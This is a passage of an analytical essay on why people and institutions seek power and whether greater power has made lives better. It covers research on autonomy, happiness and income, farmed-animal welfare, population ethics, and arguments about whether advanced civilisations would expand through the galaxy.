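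### Do people want influence or independence?

*Power Basis Theory* (Pratto, Lee and colleagues, 2011) mentions two common answers to why people want power. One is that some people have a peculiar hunger for it, and the other is that it enables people in general to get what they want.

The first answer draws on the psychologist David McClelland's idea of a "power motive", which *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* describes as a tendency to enjoy influencing others and to dislike being influenced by them. This is close to Mill's immediate pleasure. A hedonist can still call influence a means to that pleasure, but no amount of food or comfort would replace influence for someone with a strong power motive. Such people may stay interested in power as they grow richer, since *Social Support as a Stress Buffer or Stress Amplifier* describes motives of this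 kind as relatively stable over time, like personality traits.

The second answer leaves open what people hope to get from power. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* distinguishes control over other people's outcomes, which psychologists often call "influence", from control over one's own, which they often call "autonomy". A manager who directs 50 employees but has to obey her own boss in everything has a lot of influence but little autonomy.

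*Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, by Leach, Weick and Lammers, reviews earlier studies in which people who could increase either their influence over others or their own autonomy more often chose autonomy. Gaining autonomy can also satisfy the desire for power, while gaining influence did not in nine earlier studies that Lammers led in Europe, the United States and India. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* reports a similar result from Ena Inesi and colleagues: people who lacked power wanted more choice, and people who had plenty of choice strove less for power. These experiments are some of the best evidence that the desire for power can be satisfied, at least for people who mainly want to run their own lives.

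Leach and colleagues then asked whether influence brings autonomy. They combined new data from 298 students with data from 498 people in earlier studies. Participants wrote about a time when they had controlled others, had no control over others, had been free from others' control, or had been under it. Some of the students instead wrote about a trip to buy groceries, as a neutral comparison. All participants then rated their influence and autonomy in the situation they had described. The effect size, g, is the difference between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary).

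| Comparison | Rating | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling others, compared with having no control over others | Autonomy | 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.77 |
| Controlling others, compared with being free from others' control | Autonomy | −0.70 | −1.29 to −0.11 |
| Controlling others, compared with being under others' control | Autonomy | 1.41 | 0.78 to 2.04 |
| Being under others' control, compared with buying groceries | Influence | −0.60 | −0.97 to −0.23 |

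People who remembered controlling others had felt much freer than those who remembered being under someone's control, but not clearly freer than those who had controlled nobody. The interval for that last comparison is wide, so a fairly large effect is still possible. In a second study, of 266 students, the correlation between feeling influential and feeling in control of one's life was only 0.21, so each accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The link was stronger among students who felt they had little power. Escaping a bad boss may therefore increase someone's freedom much more than becoming a boss.

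The students in both studies, mostly young women, reported on everyday situations. The results are weak evidence about presidents or billionaires, who may want power for quite different reasons. The studies also measured how power feels, which is only indirect evidence of why people seek it.

Economists have measured the desire for control by testing what people will give up for it. *Allure of Power* (2025) cites several experiments in which people preferred to make a decision themselves even when this did not raise their payoffs. In one of them, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found the point at which each person was indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it over. They later offered the same people the payoffs from both options as lotteries that involved no decision. Most people valued the lottery from handing over the decision more highly, so they had been willing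 to give up money to stay in control. People may sometimes do this because they wrongly believe that things turn out better when they choose for themselves, which psychologists call the illusion of control.

Some people will also pay for power over others. The economists Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman reported in 2020 that a substantial fraction of their participants accepted lower payoffs to decide what someone else would receive, although this brought them no other benefit. So the desire for autonomy cannot fully explain why people want power. Most people may mainly want control over their own lives, but even a minority who enjoy controlling others could have a large effect if they end up in charge.

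### Can states and firms seek power that nobody in them values?

Russell argued that where anyone can compete for powerful posts, the people who most want power are the most likely to get it. If one person in ten loves power for its own sake, and these people are nine times as likely as others to seek and win office, they will hold half the offices. If they are again nine times as likely to rise from ordinary office to the leadership, they will make up 90 per cent of the leaders.

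A state can therefore pursue power that most of its citizens don't care about. Russell believed that the people who run any organisation enjoy power in a way its ordinary members do not, so a government is likely to want conquest more than its people do. He expected the citizens' love of independence to balance the officials' love of power at some point, but feared that schools and propaganda could keep moving that point in the government's favour. He was writing in 1938, with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in mind. The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe suggest he overestimated propaganda, since four decades of it had not made people there content with communist rule.

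In Russell's account, at least the leaders value the power. An institution can also make a decision that all its members oppose. Suppose a council of three will found a colony only if it is safe, affordable and useful.

| Member | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Is it useful? | Should we found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
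| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on the three conditions separately and goes ahead when all of them pass, it will found a colony that no council member wants. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied such conflicts between a group's judgements and those of its members. A direct vote on the colony would prevent this, so the problem is most likely to arise where separate departments settle separate questions, or where the rules don't allow anyone to reopen the decision.

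Ordinary incentives probably matter more often. In a large company, each manager may try to enlarge her department because large departments are safer from cuts, while employees want wages and shareholders want dividends. The company grows, although everyone there treats its growth only as a means to something else. Because each of them can always use a little more safety or income, the growth need not stop at a size that would suit them all.

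An organisation that has achieved its goal may also look for another use for its staff and money. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. When vaccination was bringing the disease under control, the charity took up birth defects instead of closing. Its supporters valued the new work, so this was not a pursuit of power that nobody wanted.

Russell also thought that an organisation held together by hatred, pride or the pleasure of contest would probably break up if it ever became worldwide, because it would have no enemies left. He thought old organisations could also become too rigid to keep their power, and gave the example of imperial China, whose officials had succeeded for so long with the Confucian classics that they could not see the need for any other knowledge in dealing with the West.

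He insisted that good and bad exist primarily in the lives of individuals. He suspected that philosophers who call a state admirable while most of its citizens are wretched are making excuses for its rulers. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all agree that a state's power matters for welfare only through its effects on people's lives. The fact that a state or company has grown for centuries is therefore poor evidence that its growth did anyone good.

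## Has greater power made people happier?

Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been able to ask people directly whether their lives go better as their societies grow more powerful. Their surveys rarely measure power, so most studies compare happiness with income. Income is a fair stand-in for a household's power to get what it wants, but a rougher one for a country's power because it leaves out armies and influence. For earlier periods there is only indirect evidence, such as the skeletons of early farmers.

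### Two ways of asking

Most worldwide comparisons use a question that the psychologist Hadley Cantril first put to Americans in 1959. People imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and say which step they are on. The polling company Gallup now asks this in more than 140 countries. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) analyses over 1.5 million of these answers from 2009 to 2019. The average was 4.5 in low-income countries and 6.7 in high-income ones.

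Other studies measure mood, either at that moment or on the day before. Mood and ladder scores can differ a lot. A father who has been up all night with a new baby might rate his life 9 and his mood 3. A hedonist should care mainly about mood, whereas the ladder comes closer to measuring whether people have got what they want.

*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) cites evidence that the ladder is more sensitive to power and wealth than a plain question about life satisfaction. If the ladder makes people think about power, it may exaggerate how much power contributes to their happiness.

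### Easterlin's paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox and still disagree about whether it is real.

In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) compared countries' long-run trends in average happiness and income per person to test whether happiness had risen more where income grew faster. They found no statistically significant relationship in 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data, or in 96 countries with an average of 14. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that a country growing one percentage point faster would need 1,000 years to gain one extra point of happiness based on the first dataset, or 500 years based on the second.

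These samples leave out former communist countries whose surveys began only after their economies had collapsed. Happiness usually falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so including countries observed only during a recovery could make growth seem to raise happiness more than it does. That is a reasonable argument for leaving them out, but when they are included, faster growth goes with a significantly larger rise in happiness.

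Easterlin and O'Connor explain the paradox mainly by social comparison. People judge their income by what others earn, so winning the lottery makes someone happier, but it wouldn't if everyone else won too. Growth may also bring pollution, congestion or weaker social ties that offset some of its benefits.

In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Stevenson and Wolfers rejected the paradox. Using data from more countries than Easterlin had in 1974, they found that richer countries were clearly happier and that this relationship didn't stop at any level of income. They also found that happiness had risen with economic growth within countries, and concluded that absolute income matters more than comparison with others. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that Stevenson and Wolfers used data series that were too short. In a later version, they left out the latest available wave of one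 survey and cut another into ten-year segments, so their results may mostly reflect booms and recessions.

The two sides differ less in their estimates than in their conclusions. A country that grows one percentage point faster for a century ends up 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. In Oparina and colleagues' comparison of individuals, having 2.7 times the income is associated with being only 0.4 points higher on the ladder. So even if growth helped a whole country as much as a higher income seems to help one person, a gain of one point would take about 250 years of this faster growth. Easterlin and O'Connor's figure of 500 years therefore implies an effect half as strong, which is still far from zero. O'Connor cites their largest estimate of the effect, one point in 100 years, as evidence that growth does little, but it implies an effect more than twice as strong as the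 comparison between individuals does. Their results cannot rule out zero, but an effect of a plausible size would also be hard to detect with this method.

The newest evidence suggests that the effect of growth on happiness may depend on how rich a country already is. Oparina and colleagues find that between 2009 and 2019, happiness rose with national income in low-income and middle-income countries but not in high-income ones. O'Connor denies that growth helps poor countries more. In Nigeria, for example, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. Neither finding settles the matter, because eleven years is a short period for identifying a long-run trend, and Nigeria is only one country, where much of the new income may not have reached ordinary people.

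Among rich countries, the richer ones are happier on average, but the difference is no longer significant once Oparina and colleagues adjust for things such as healthy life expectancy, social support and corruption. If a country is healthier because it can afford better hospitals, the adjustment removes part of wealth's effect on happiness. Oparina and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether this is so.

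### Have people changed what they mean by "10"?

Suppose a woman in 1959 rated her life 7 out of 10, and her granddaughter, who has better medicine and more freedom to choose her work, gives the same rating now. The granddaughter may feel no better than her grandmother did because her expectations have risen with her circumstances, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Or she may feel better but rate her life more strictly because the best life she can imagine has improved. This is called rescaling, and it could hide a real gain in happiness when the scale stops at 10.

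In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) try to correct for rescaling by using surveys that also asked people to rate their lives as they were five years earlier. Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average in 1959, but when asked in 1964 to rate their lives five years earlier, they gave an average of only 5.92. Prati and Senik attribute about 0.12 points of this 0.66-point gap to faulty memory, because people underrate their past by that much even after two weeks, and the remaining 0.54 to people rating their lives more strictly. If the whole scale had shifted by that amount, the 1964 average of 6.81 would be equivalent to 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

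Repeating this up to 2008, they find that American satisfaction roughly doubled. If they assume instead that the bottom of the scale stayed fixed while the top rose, it reached 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times its starting level. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. (It would be wrong to conclude that Americans became two and a half times as happy, unless a life at step 0 contains no happiness at all.)

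The method assumes that people remember how they felt. Easterlin thought that they instead remember their circumstances, such as a smaller house, and judge them by today's standards, which would make them underrate their past even if nobody had become happier. Prati and Senik accept that no study has conclusively separated the two explanations, but they have one suggestive case. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, whereas the corrected figures show a marked fall. It is hard to believe that the war didn't affect how Ukrainians felt, so some rescaling seems likely, and it can evidently hide losses as well as gains.

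Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looks for rescaling in the effects of life events. If divorce lowered reported satisfaction by 1 point in the 1990s and by 0.8 now, each point on the scale might stand for a larger change in happiness than before. But divorce might instead have become less painful. A reader raised a similar objection in response to *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, an earlier post on the same problem.

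### Does more money stop improving mood?

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being rose with income only up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Many people took this to mean that money beyond about $75,000 does not make anyone happier. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, collected more than a million reports of how Americans felt at the moment they were asked, and found that happiness rose with the logarithm of income as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

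The two sides then reanalysed his data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found the flattening only among the least happy 20 per cent of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, happiness in this group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped rising. For people in the middle it kept rising steadily, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 study had missed this because its measure could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

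One interpretation is that more money cannot do much about grief or depression once someone is comfortably off. The joint paper is good evidence against a general limit at $75,000, but it compares richer with poorer Americans at one time, so we can't tell from it whether Americans would be happier if they all became richer.

### The 2026 World Happiness Report

The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) shows that happiness can change a great deal within two decades. In 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 placed themselves higher on the ladder in 2023–2025 than people that age did in 2006–2010. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, however, their average fell by 0.86 points, even though all four countries grew richer over the period. The slope that Oparina and colleagues estimate implies a gap that large between two people when one earns nearly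 nine times as much as the other. The report examines social media as a possible cause of the fall.

Countries' happiness rankings don't follow military or economic power either. In the *World Happiness Report 2026*, Costa Rica came fourth, the United States 23rd and Britain 29th. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has roughly a third of American income per person. But it is still far richer than almost any society before 1900, so its ranking is weak evidence about whether people could be as happy with very little power.

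### The rising cost of each further point

If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, then

W = a + 0.4 × ln(Y)

where W is a person's place on the ladder, Y is income and a is a constant. The slope of 0.4 comes from Oparina and colleagues' comparison of individuals, other things being equal. Doubling someone's income adds 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28 points, whether it goes from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $5 million to $10 million. To gain a full point, income has to rise by a factor of e^(1/0.4), which is about 12. That takes 3.6 doublings.

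Each further point therefore costs 12 times as much as the one before. Someone on $10,000 a year would need another $112,000 a year to gain one point, a further $1.4 million to gain a second, and a further $17 million to gain a third. How steep the climb is depends on the slope:

| Estimate | Slope | Doublings of income for one point | Income must rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark in a 2023 textbook | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28 |
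| Oparina and colleagues, other things equal | 0.4 | 3.6 | 12 |
| Oparina and colleagues, no adjustments | 0.57 | 2.5 | 6 |

The textbook figure comes from *Income* (Layard and De Neve, 2023). Studies of lottery winners in Sweden and twins in China show effects similar to the unadjusted slope, so income and happiness are probably not linked only because cheerful people earn more.

These slopes describe what happens when one person becomes richer than others. To see what happens when everyone does, the formula needs a term for comparison:

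W = a + b × ln(Y) + c × ln(Y/Z)

Z is the typical income of the people someone compares himself with. A survey taken at one time picks up both effects, so the slope it finds is b + c. But if all incomes double, Y/Z stays the same and only b matters. Suppose that b + c is 0.4 and comparison accounts for half of it. Doubling everyone's income would then add only 0.14 points, and a full point would take 7.2 doublings, or about 150 times as much income. If comparison accounted for all of it, growth would add nothing.

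In *Does Relative Income Matter?* (2009), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell conclude that other people's incomes reduce the happiness people get from their own, and that this helps explain the flat trends in the United States and Germany. Stevenson and Wolfers think the effect of comparison is more limited. Nobody has established how much of the slope is due to b and how much to c.

None of these curves can safely be extended far beyond today's incomes. Only 1 per cent of the people in the Gallup data had household incomes above $75,000, adjusted for household size and local prices. The logarithmic curve fits well up to about $11,500, but above that most people are more satisfied than it predicts. It also has no upper limit, whereas the ladder stops at 10. If incomes rose in proportion to energy use until humanity used the Sun's whole output, a slope of 0.4 would raise the average from 5.5 to 17.5,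 which a survey using the ladder could not record however satisfied people were.

### Power over others, and rank

There is less research on whether power over other people makes anyone happier. The psychologist Yona Kifer and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who felt most powerful were 16 per cent more satisfied with their lives than those who felt least powerful, and 26 per cent more satisfied with their jobs. In experiments, making people feel powerful also raised their well-being, apparently because it let them act more like themselves. But people can feel powerful because they have no boss as well as because they have power over others, and happiness may itself make people feel more powerful.

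Promotions provide a better test, since researchers can follow the same person before and after. The economists David Johnston and Wang-Sheng Lee did this with Australian survey data in 2013. People who were promoted liked their jobs more for a while, but their life satisfaction hardly changed, and their mental health was worse two years later. Most promotions also bring higher pay, so if authority over colleagues made people much happier, their life satisfaction should have risen noticeably. However, few of these people gained power comparable to a president's.

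Some of the benefits of power depend on rank. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that the respect people received within their own circle predicted their happiness better than their income or education did. When business students moved from their course into jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their standing among the people around them.

Rank may explain much of the effect of income on satisfaction. In a study of more than 10,000 British adults, published in 2010, Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore found that a person's satisfaction depended on the share of comparable people who earned less. Once they took this into account, income itself made no clear difference. Suppose satisfaction were 5 + 2r, where r is a person's rank from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Average rank is always 1/2, so average satisfaction would be 6 in both a farming village and a civilisation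 that had settled the galaxy.

No study shows how much of the happiness from power over others depends on rank, but such power always requires someone to obey. If a manager gains half a point of satisfaction from directing ten people, and each of them loses a tenth of a point by having a manager, the group loses half a point in total. Hierarchies can still raise total welfare through what they produce, such as hospitals and bridges, but that benefit comes from the power to do things rather than from power over others.

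### Those whom the surveys leave out

Happiness surveys measure how satisfied people are, but not how long they live. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty do. World life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to 73. Suppose average satisfaction had been 5.5 throughout. Multiplying it by life expectancy gives 165 in 1800 and about 400 now, although surveys would have found no change. This calculation treats a year at step 0 of the ladder as worth nothing and every year above it as good, which is debatable. Still, people could not have prevented so many early deaths without vaccines, clean water and plentiful food, so the fall in child mortality is much stronger evidence than the ladder scores that power has improved human lives.

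The surveys also leave out people killed by more powerful groups. A survey of the Chatham Islands after the invasion of 1835, for example, would have missed the Moriori whom the invaders killed and recorded mostly the views of the victors.

Farmed animals are by far the largest group outside the surveys. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, farmers slaughtered about 76 billion chickens in 2023, compared with fewer than 7 billion in 1961. The yearly number per person rose from about two to more than nine. Including pigs, cattle and other land animals, the total is now over 80 billion a year. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019, roughly nine times as many as in 1990. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates that shrimp farms kill about 440 billion shrimp a year.

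These numbers grew because humans became more powerful. Cheap grain, heated sheds, antibiotics and selective breeding let farmers raise billions of chickens, and rising incomes let more people buy them. Many of these animals probably have bad lives. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that some can barely walk, and many laying hens spend their lives in cages too small for them to spread their wings.

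Animal suffering on this scale could mean that human power has reduced total welfare. About 5 billion more people and roughly 25 billion more farmed land animals are alive at any one time than in 1961. If each additional person's life adds 1 unit of welfare a year, and each additional animal's life subtracts more than 0.2 units, the animals' losses outweigh the additional people's gains. Including improvements in the lives of people who would have existed anyway would raise that threshold, while including fish and shrimp could lower it a great deal.

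The true figure could be above or below 0.2, depending on how intensely a chicken can suffer and how much its suffering counts beside a human's. There is no agreed way to measure either. Some farmed animals, such as cattle on good pasture, may have lives worth living, so having more of them would add to the total. Farming has also taken over the habitats of many wild animals, whose lives might have been good or bad. The evidence that shrimp feel anything is weaker than the evidence for chickens, but there are so many shrimp that even a small chance matters.

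Greater power also makes it easier to treat animals well. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, a step that would have been harder for a society short of food. So far, though, the number of farm animals has grown much faster than the protections for them.

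## If power only serves happiness, how much of it is enough?

If each further point of life satisfaction takes about 12 times as much income as the one before, people who want power only in order to be happy should eventually find that more of it isn't worth the effort. But this assumes a fixed population. Resources that would do almost nothing for anyone already alive could give a good life to someone who would otherwise never exist. If that person's happiness counts too, there may be no amount of power beyond which more would stop being useful.

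A simple model makes the difference precise. Let c be what a person consumes in a year, and let c₀ be the level of consumption at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Her welfare in that year is

w = ln(c/c₀)

Someone who consumes c₀ has a welfare of 0, and someone who consumes ten times as much has 2.3. (Nobody knows how large c₀ really is.)

### Enough for a fixed number of people

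If N people share resources R equally, each has a welfare of ln(R/(N × c₀)). Doubling the resources always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to each person's welfare, so welfare has no ceiling in this model. But if getting more resources is even a small burden, there is a limit to how much is worth having. Suppose the work and worry behind each extra c₀ of yearly consumption reduces someone's welfare by 0.001 units. She should stop at 1,000 c₀, because beyond that another c₀ adds less than 0.001.

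Humanity may already use enough energy to give everyone now alive a high-quality life. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* assumes that 75 billion joules a year is enough for one person to live such a life. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), humanity used 19.6 trillion watts in 2021, which comes to about 78 billion joules a year for each of 7.9 billion people. Many people get far less than the average, but in principle sharing energy more evenly could fix that without increasing the total.

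*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), by the NASA scientist Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for a larger population. Centauri Dreams reports that they considered 30 billion people with a high standard of living. If each person used 75 billion joules a year, together they would use about 71 trillion watts, or 0.04 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Kopparapu infers that other civilisations "may not feel compelled to expand all over the galaxy", though he thinks they might still spread to nearby stars. His argument concerns the needs of a population of a given size, so it does not apply to a civilisation that wants to make room for more people.

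### When new people count

Suppose a civilisation can choose its population and wants the highest total welfare, which is

N × ln(R/(N × c₀))

When a newcomer arrives, the others have to give up a share c. At that level of consumption, each unit of resources is worth 1/c to them, so together they lose c × 1/c = 1. Adding people therefore raises total welfare as long as a newcomer's own welfare is above 1. The total is highest when ln(c/c₀) = 1, so each person consumes e × c₀, or about 2.7 times the neutral level. Everyone then has a welfare of 1, so total welfare equals the population, R/(e × c₀), and rises in direct proportion to resources.

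| Resources | Total welfare of a fixed 100 people | Total welfare with the best population |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 c₀ | 230 | 368 |
| 2,000 c₀ | 300 | 736 |
| 1 trillion c₀ | 2,303 | 368 billion |

With a billion times the resources, the fixed population's total welfare increases tenfold, while the growing population's increases a billionfold. A civilisation that aims at total welfare is therefore as acquisitive as one that wants power for its own sake. The two would still behave differently, because the civilisation that cares about welfare eventually has to use its resources for people, and would leave a planet alone if mining it did more harm than good.

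*Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* (2021) estimates that the Earth could support about 50 billion people in great comfort and the Solar System 10 quadrillion, using a billion times as much solar power. That is 200,000 times as many people, each with 5,000 times as much power. In the logarithmic model, a total-welfare maximiser would consider this wasteful and would prefer to keep living standards at the Earth's level and create another 5,000 times as many people.

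With the slope of 0.4 from Oparina and colleagues, the life that maximises total welfare is only 0.4 ladder points above neutral, which many readers will find unattractive. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a more extreme implication of the total view the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Creating such lives is not optimal in the model, because they use resources inefficiently. A person who consumes 1.1 c₀ produces 0.09 units of welfare per c₀, compared with 0.37 at the best level. But the model still implies that enough of these lives would be better than a smaller, happier population.

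The speed of light would still keep a total-welfare maximiser from growing exponentially for ever. And most people don't decide how many children to have by maximising total welfare, as low fertility in rich countries shows.

### Average, critical-level and person-affecting views

The average view values welfare per person. Doubling resources adds 0.69 to the average, but so does halving the number of people who share them, so this view gives little reason to settle the galaxy. Taken literally, it favours a tiny population with immense wealth, as long as there are enough people to run the machines and keep one another company. Few philosophers accept the view, because it also implies that if everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

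The critical-level view is meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by counting a new life as good only if its welfare exceeds some positive level k. In the model, the best consumption per person becomes e^(1+k) × c₀, and the total value is R/(e^(1+k) × c₀). If k is 2, each person consumes about 20 c₀ instead of 2.7 c₀, and there are about a seventh as many people. The value is still proportional to R, so doubling resources still doubles it, and the civilisation is no less acquisitive than before.

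Person-affecting views reduce the demand for resources much more. Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but that creating happy people is morally neutral. If only those who already exist count, each doubling adds 0.69 per existing person. Over centuries, however, such views may give almost no guidance, because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Whether a civilisation builds ships or stays at home affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the two policies produce entirely different people. Neither policy makes any of those people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

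A fixed population could also need ever more resources if its members could live indefinitely. Suppose R is now a finite stock of fuel, and c₀ is the fuel used in a year of neutral life. People can burn the fuel quickly and live lavishly, or spread it over more years. Maximising their total welfare over those years is the same problem as before, with years of life in place of people. The best consumption is again e × c₀ per year, and lifetime welfare is proportional to R. So the logarithm limits the demand for resources only if people can't use extra resources to live longer.

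### Ćirković's empires and city-states

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković argues that advanced civilisations would probably stay compact, however much they could gain by spreading. He compares two models, which he admits are extreme. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star and increases its population indefinitely, much as the total view implies it should. The "city-state" stays in its own planetary system, perhaps bringing in some materials from neighbouring ones, and focuses on using what it has more efficiently. It still watches the rest of the galaxy with large telescopes and tiny probes, as Greek city-states kept scouts abroad.

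He assumes that such a civilisation consists of minds running on computers, or something similar, and cares mainly about processing information. Beyond a certain size, growth makes a computer less efficient because signals take longer to cross it. A message would take about 16 minutes to cross a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit, and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Temperature matters as well. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from a physical limit on computing. With energy E at temperature T, a computer can process at most

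I = E / (k × T × ln 2)

bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The same energy can process 30 times as many bits at 10 degrees above absolute zero as at room temperature, so they expect these civilisations to move towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that waiting until the universe has cooled could multiply the achievable computation by 10³⁰.

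But even an efficient civilisation can compute more with more energy. According to the formula, ten times the energy can process ten times as many bits at any temperature, and each extra joule processes more bits in a colder computer. A civilisation waiting for a colder universe would also have to protect its energy stock until then. Signal delay is a better reason to stay compact, although it applies only to a single mind or a closely connected society. Separate communities around different stars would not need to exchange messages quickly.

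Ćirković also counts a great deal of power as enough. His advanced civilisations use all the energy of their home planetary system, around 20 trillion times what humanity uses now, and are immune to most threats to their existence. Someone could agree with all his arguments and still expect human power to grow for thousands of years.

### Do motives for expansion disappear with biology?

Ćirković's main argument is that minds running on computers would lose most of the motivation for building an empire. Living things spread into new places because natural selection favoured ancestors that left many descendants, but these minds would have no genes to pass on or infants to protect. He finds it ironic that many futurists explain human behaviour by evolution and then expect our non-biological descendants to pursue the same goals with better tools.

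He then considers other possible motives. Much better manufacturing would remove the economic need for conquest, and he thinks religious fervour and feelings of superiority are unlikely to matter. People who want full control over their environment would prefer a simulated one, because physical matter can never be completely malleable. A civilisation would not necessarily have to leave even when its home star died, because nuclear fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the dead star's gravitational field holds at least ten times as much energy.

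The argument shows that non-biological minds need not inherit the wish to expand, but they could still have it, because a motive can outlast whatever first produced it. Human curiosity presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, yet astronomers study distant galaxies that have no effect on how many children they have. Minds copied from human brains would begin with human desires, including ambition and the wish for children, and would keep them unless someone removed them or they faded.

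Some motives for expansion are not specifically biological. Ćirković adopts the historian Steven Dick's "Intelligence Principle", that improving knowledge and intelligence drives cultural evolution. Larger telescopes and more computers serve that goal, so Bostrom's argument that resources help with almost any goal applies to it. Ćirković's own example also counts against the idea that expansion needs a biological motive. He remarks that the uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* are expanding freely through a large galaxy, though they have no biological reason to spread.

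Ćirković's ethical argument is more persuasive, though narrower. Settlers would contaminate or destroy any living things they found, and he doubts that they could justify this when they could survive by staying at home. In 2003, NASA steered its Galileo spacecraft into Jupiter to avoid a much smaller risk, that of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. Seizing resources that other intelligent beings already used would be aggression. But these objections do not apply to lifeless asteroids and empty planetary systems, and a civilisation may not do what ethics requires.

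Ćirković fears that the forces needed for an empire could be turned on its own citizens. The ancient Greeks compared empire to tyranny, and he thinks totalitarian government is one of the few dangers that would still threaten an advanced civilisation. He describes the lower risk of tyranny as only a weak advantage for the city-state. It would be weaker still if automatic probes expanded the empire without soldiers. A compact state could also be a tyranny, and its opponents would have nowhere to go.

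He calls the argument from human history the weakest. City-states have been far more common than empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen, and he quotes David Hume's view that learning flourishes among small neighbouring states. But most of the world's land has passed from small societies to large states. City-states also expanded. Many Greek ones founded colonies around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, and Athens acquired an empire. And Hume was praising competition between several independent states, which a single compact civilisation would not have.

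### What would expansion cost?

Ćirković thinks interstellar expansion will probably always take a lot of resources unless physics allows some shortcut such as a wormhole. He argues that colonies cost Spain and Portugal more than they brought in, and that expansion takes far more resources if someone has to be conquered. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) conclude nearly the opposite in *Eternity in six hours*, estimating that a civilisation able to capture most of the Sun's light could use a few hours' worth of it to send probes to every galaxy within their range.

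Their plan begins with machines that mine Mercury and turn it into mirrors orbiting the Sun. The mirrors provide energy for more mining, so the process speeds up. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, it uses up the planet in 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then send probes directly to other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and start the process again, plus enough fuel to slow down on arrival.

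| Rocket for slowing down | Probe's mass | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached | Total energy of the probes (joules) | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |
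| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes |

The times hold if the mirrors turn a third of the Sun's light into usable energy and the launchers waste half of that. Only the expansion of the universe would slow the probes without rockets. Each galaxy gets two fission or fusion probes, or 40 of the faster ones, because intergalactic dust would destroy many of the faster ones.

Nobody can build most of this yet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task people can do. They chose 30 grams partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, as in a 1980 design, the launches would need between 754 and 11,400 years of sunlight.

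They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. They assume that a fission rocket can use 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available. At 45 per cent, the fuel needed to slow the same machine would raise the probe's mass from about 31 tonnes to 9,600. The launches would then need about six days of sunlight instead of half an hour, which is still very little. Dust could be a more serious obstacle. At 99 per cent of light speed, it takes about 31 probes for one to reach the most distant galaxies, but with ten times as much dangerous dust, it would take more than 700 trillion.

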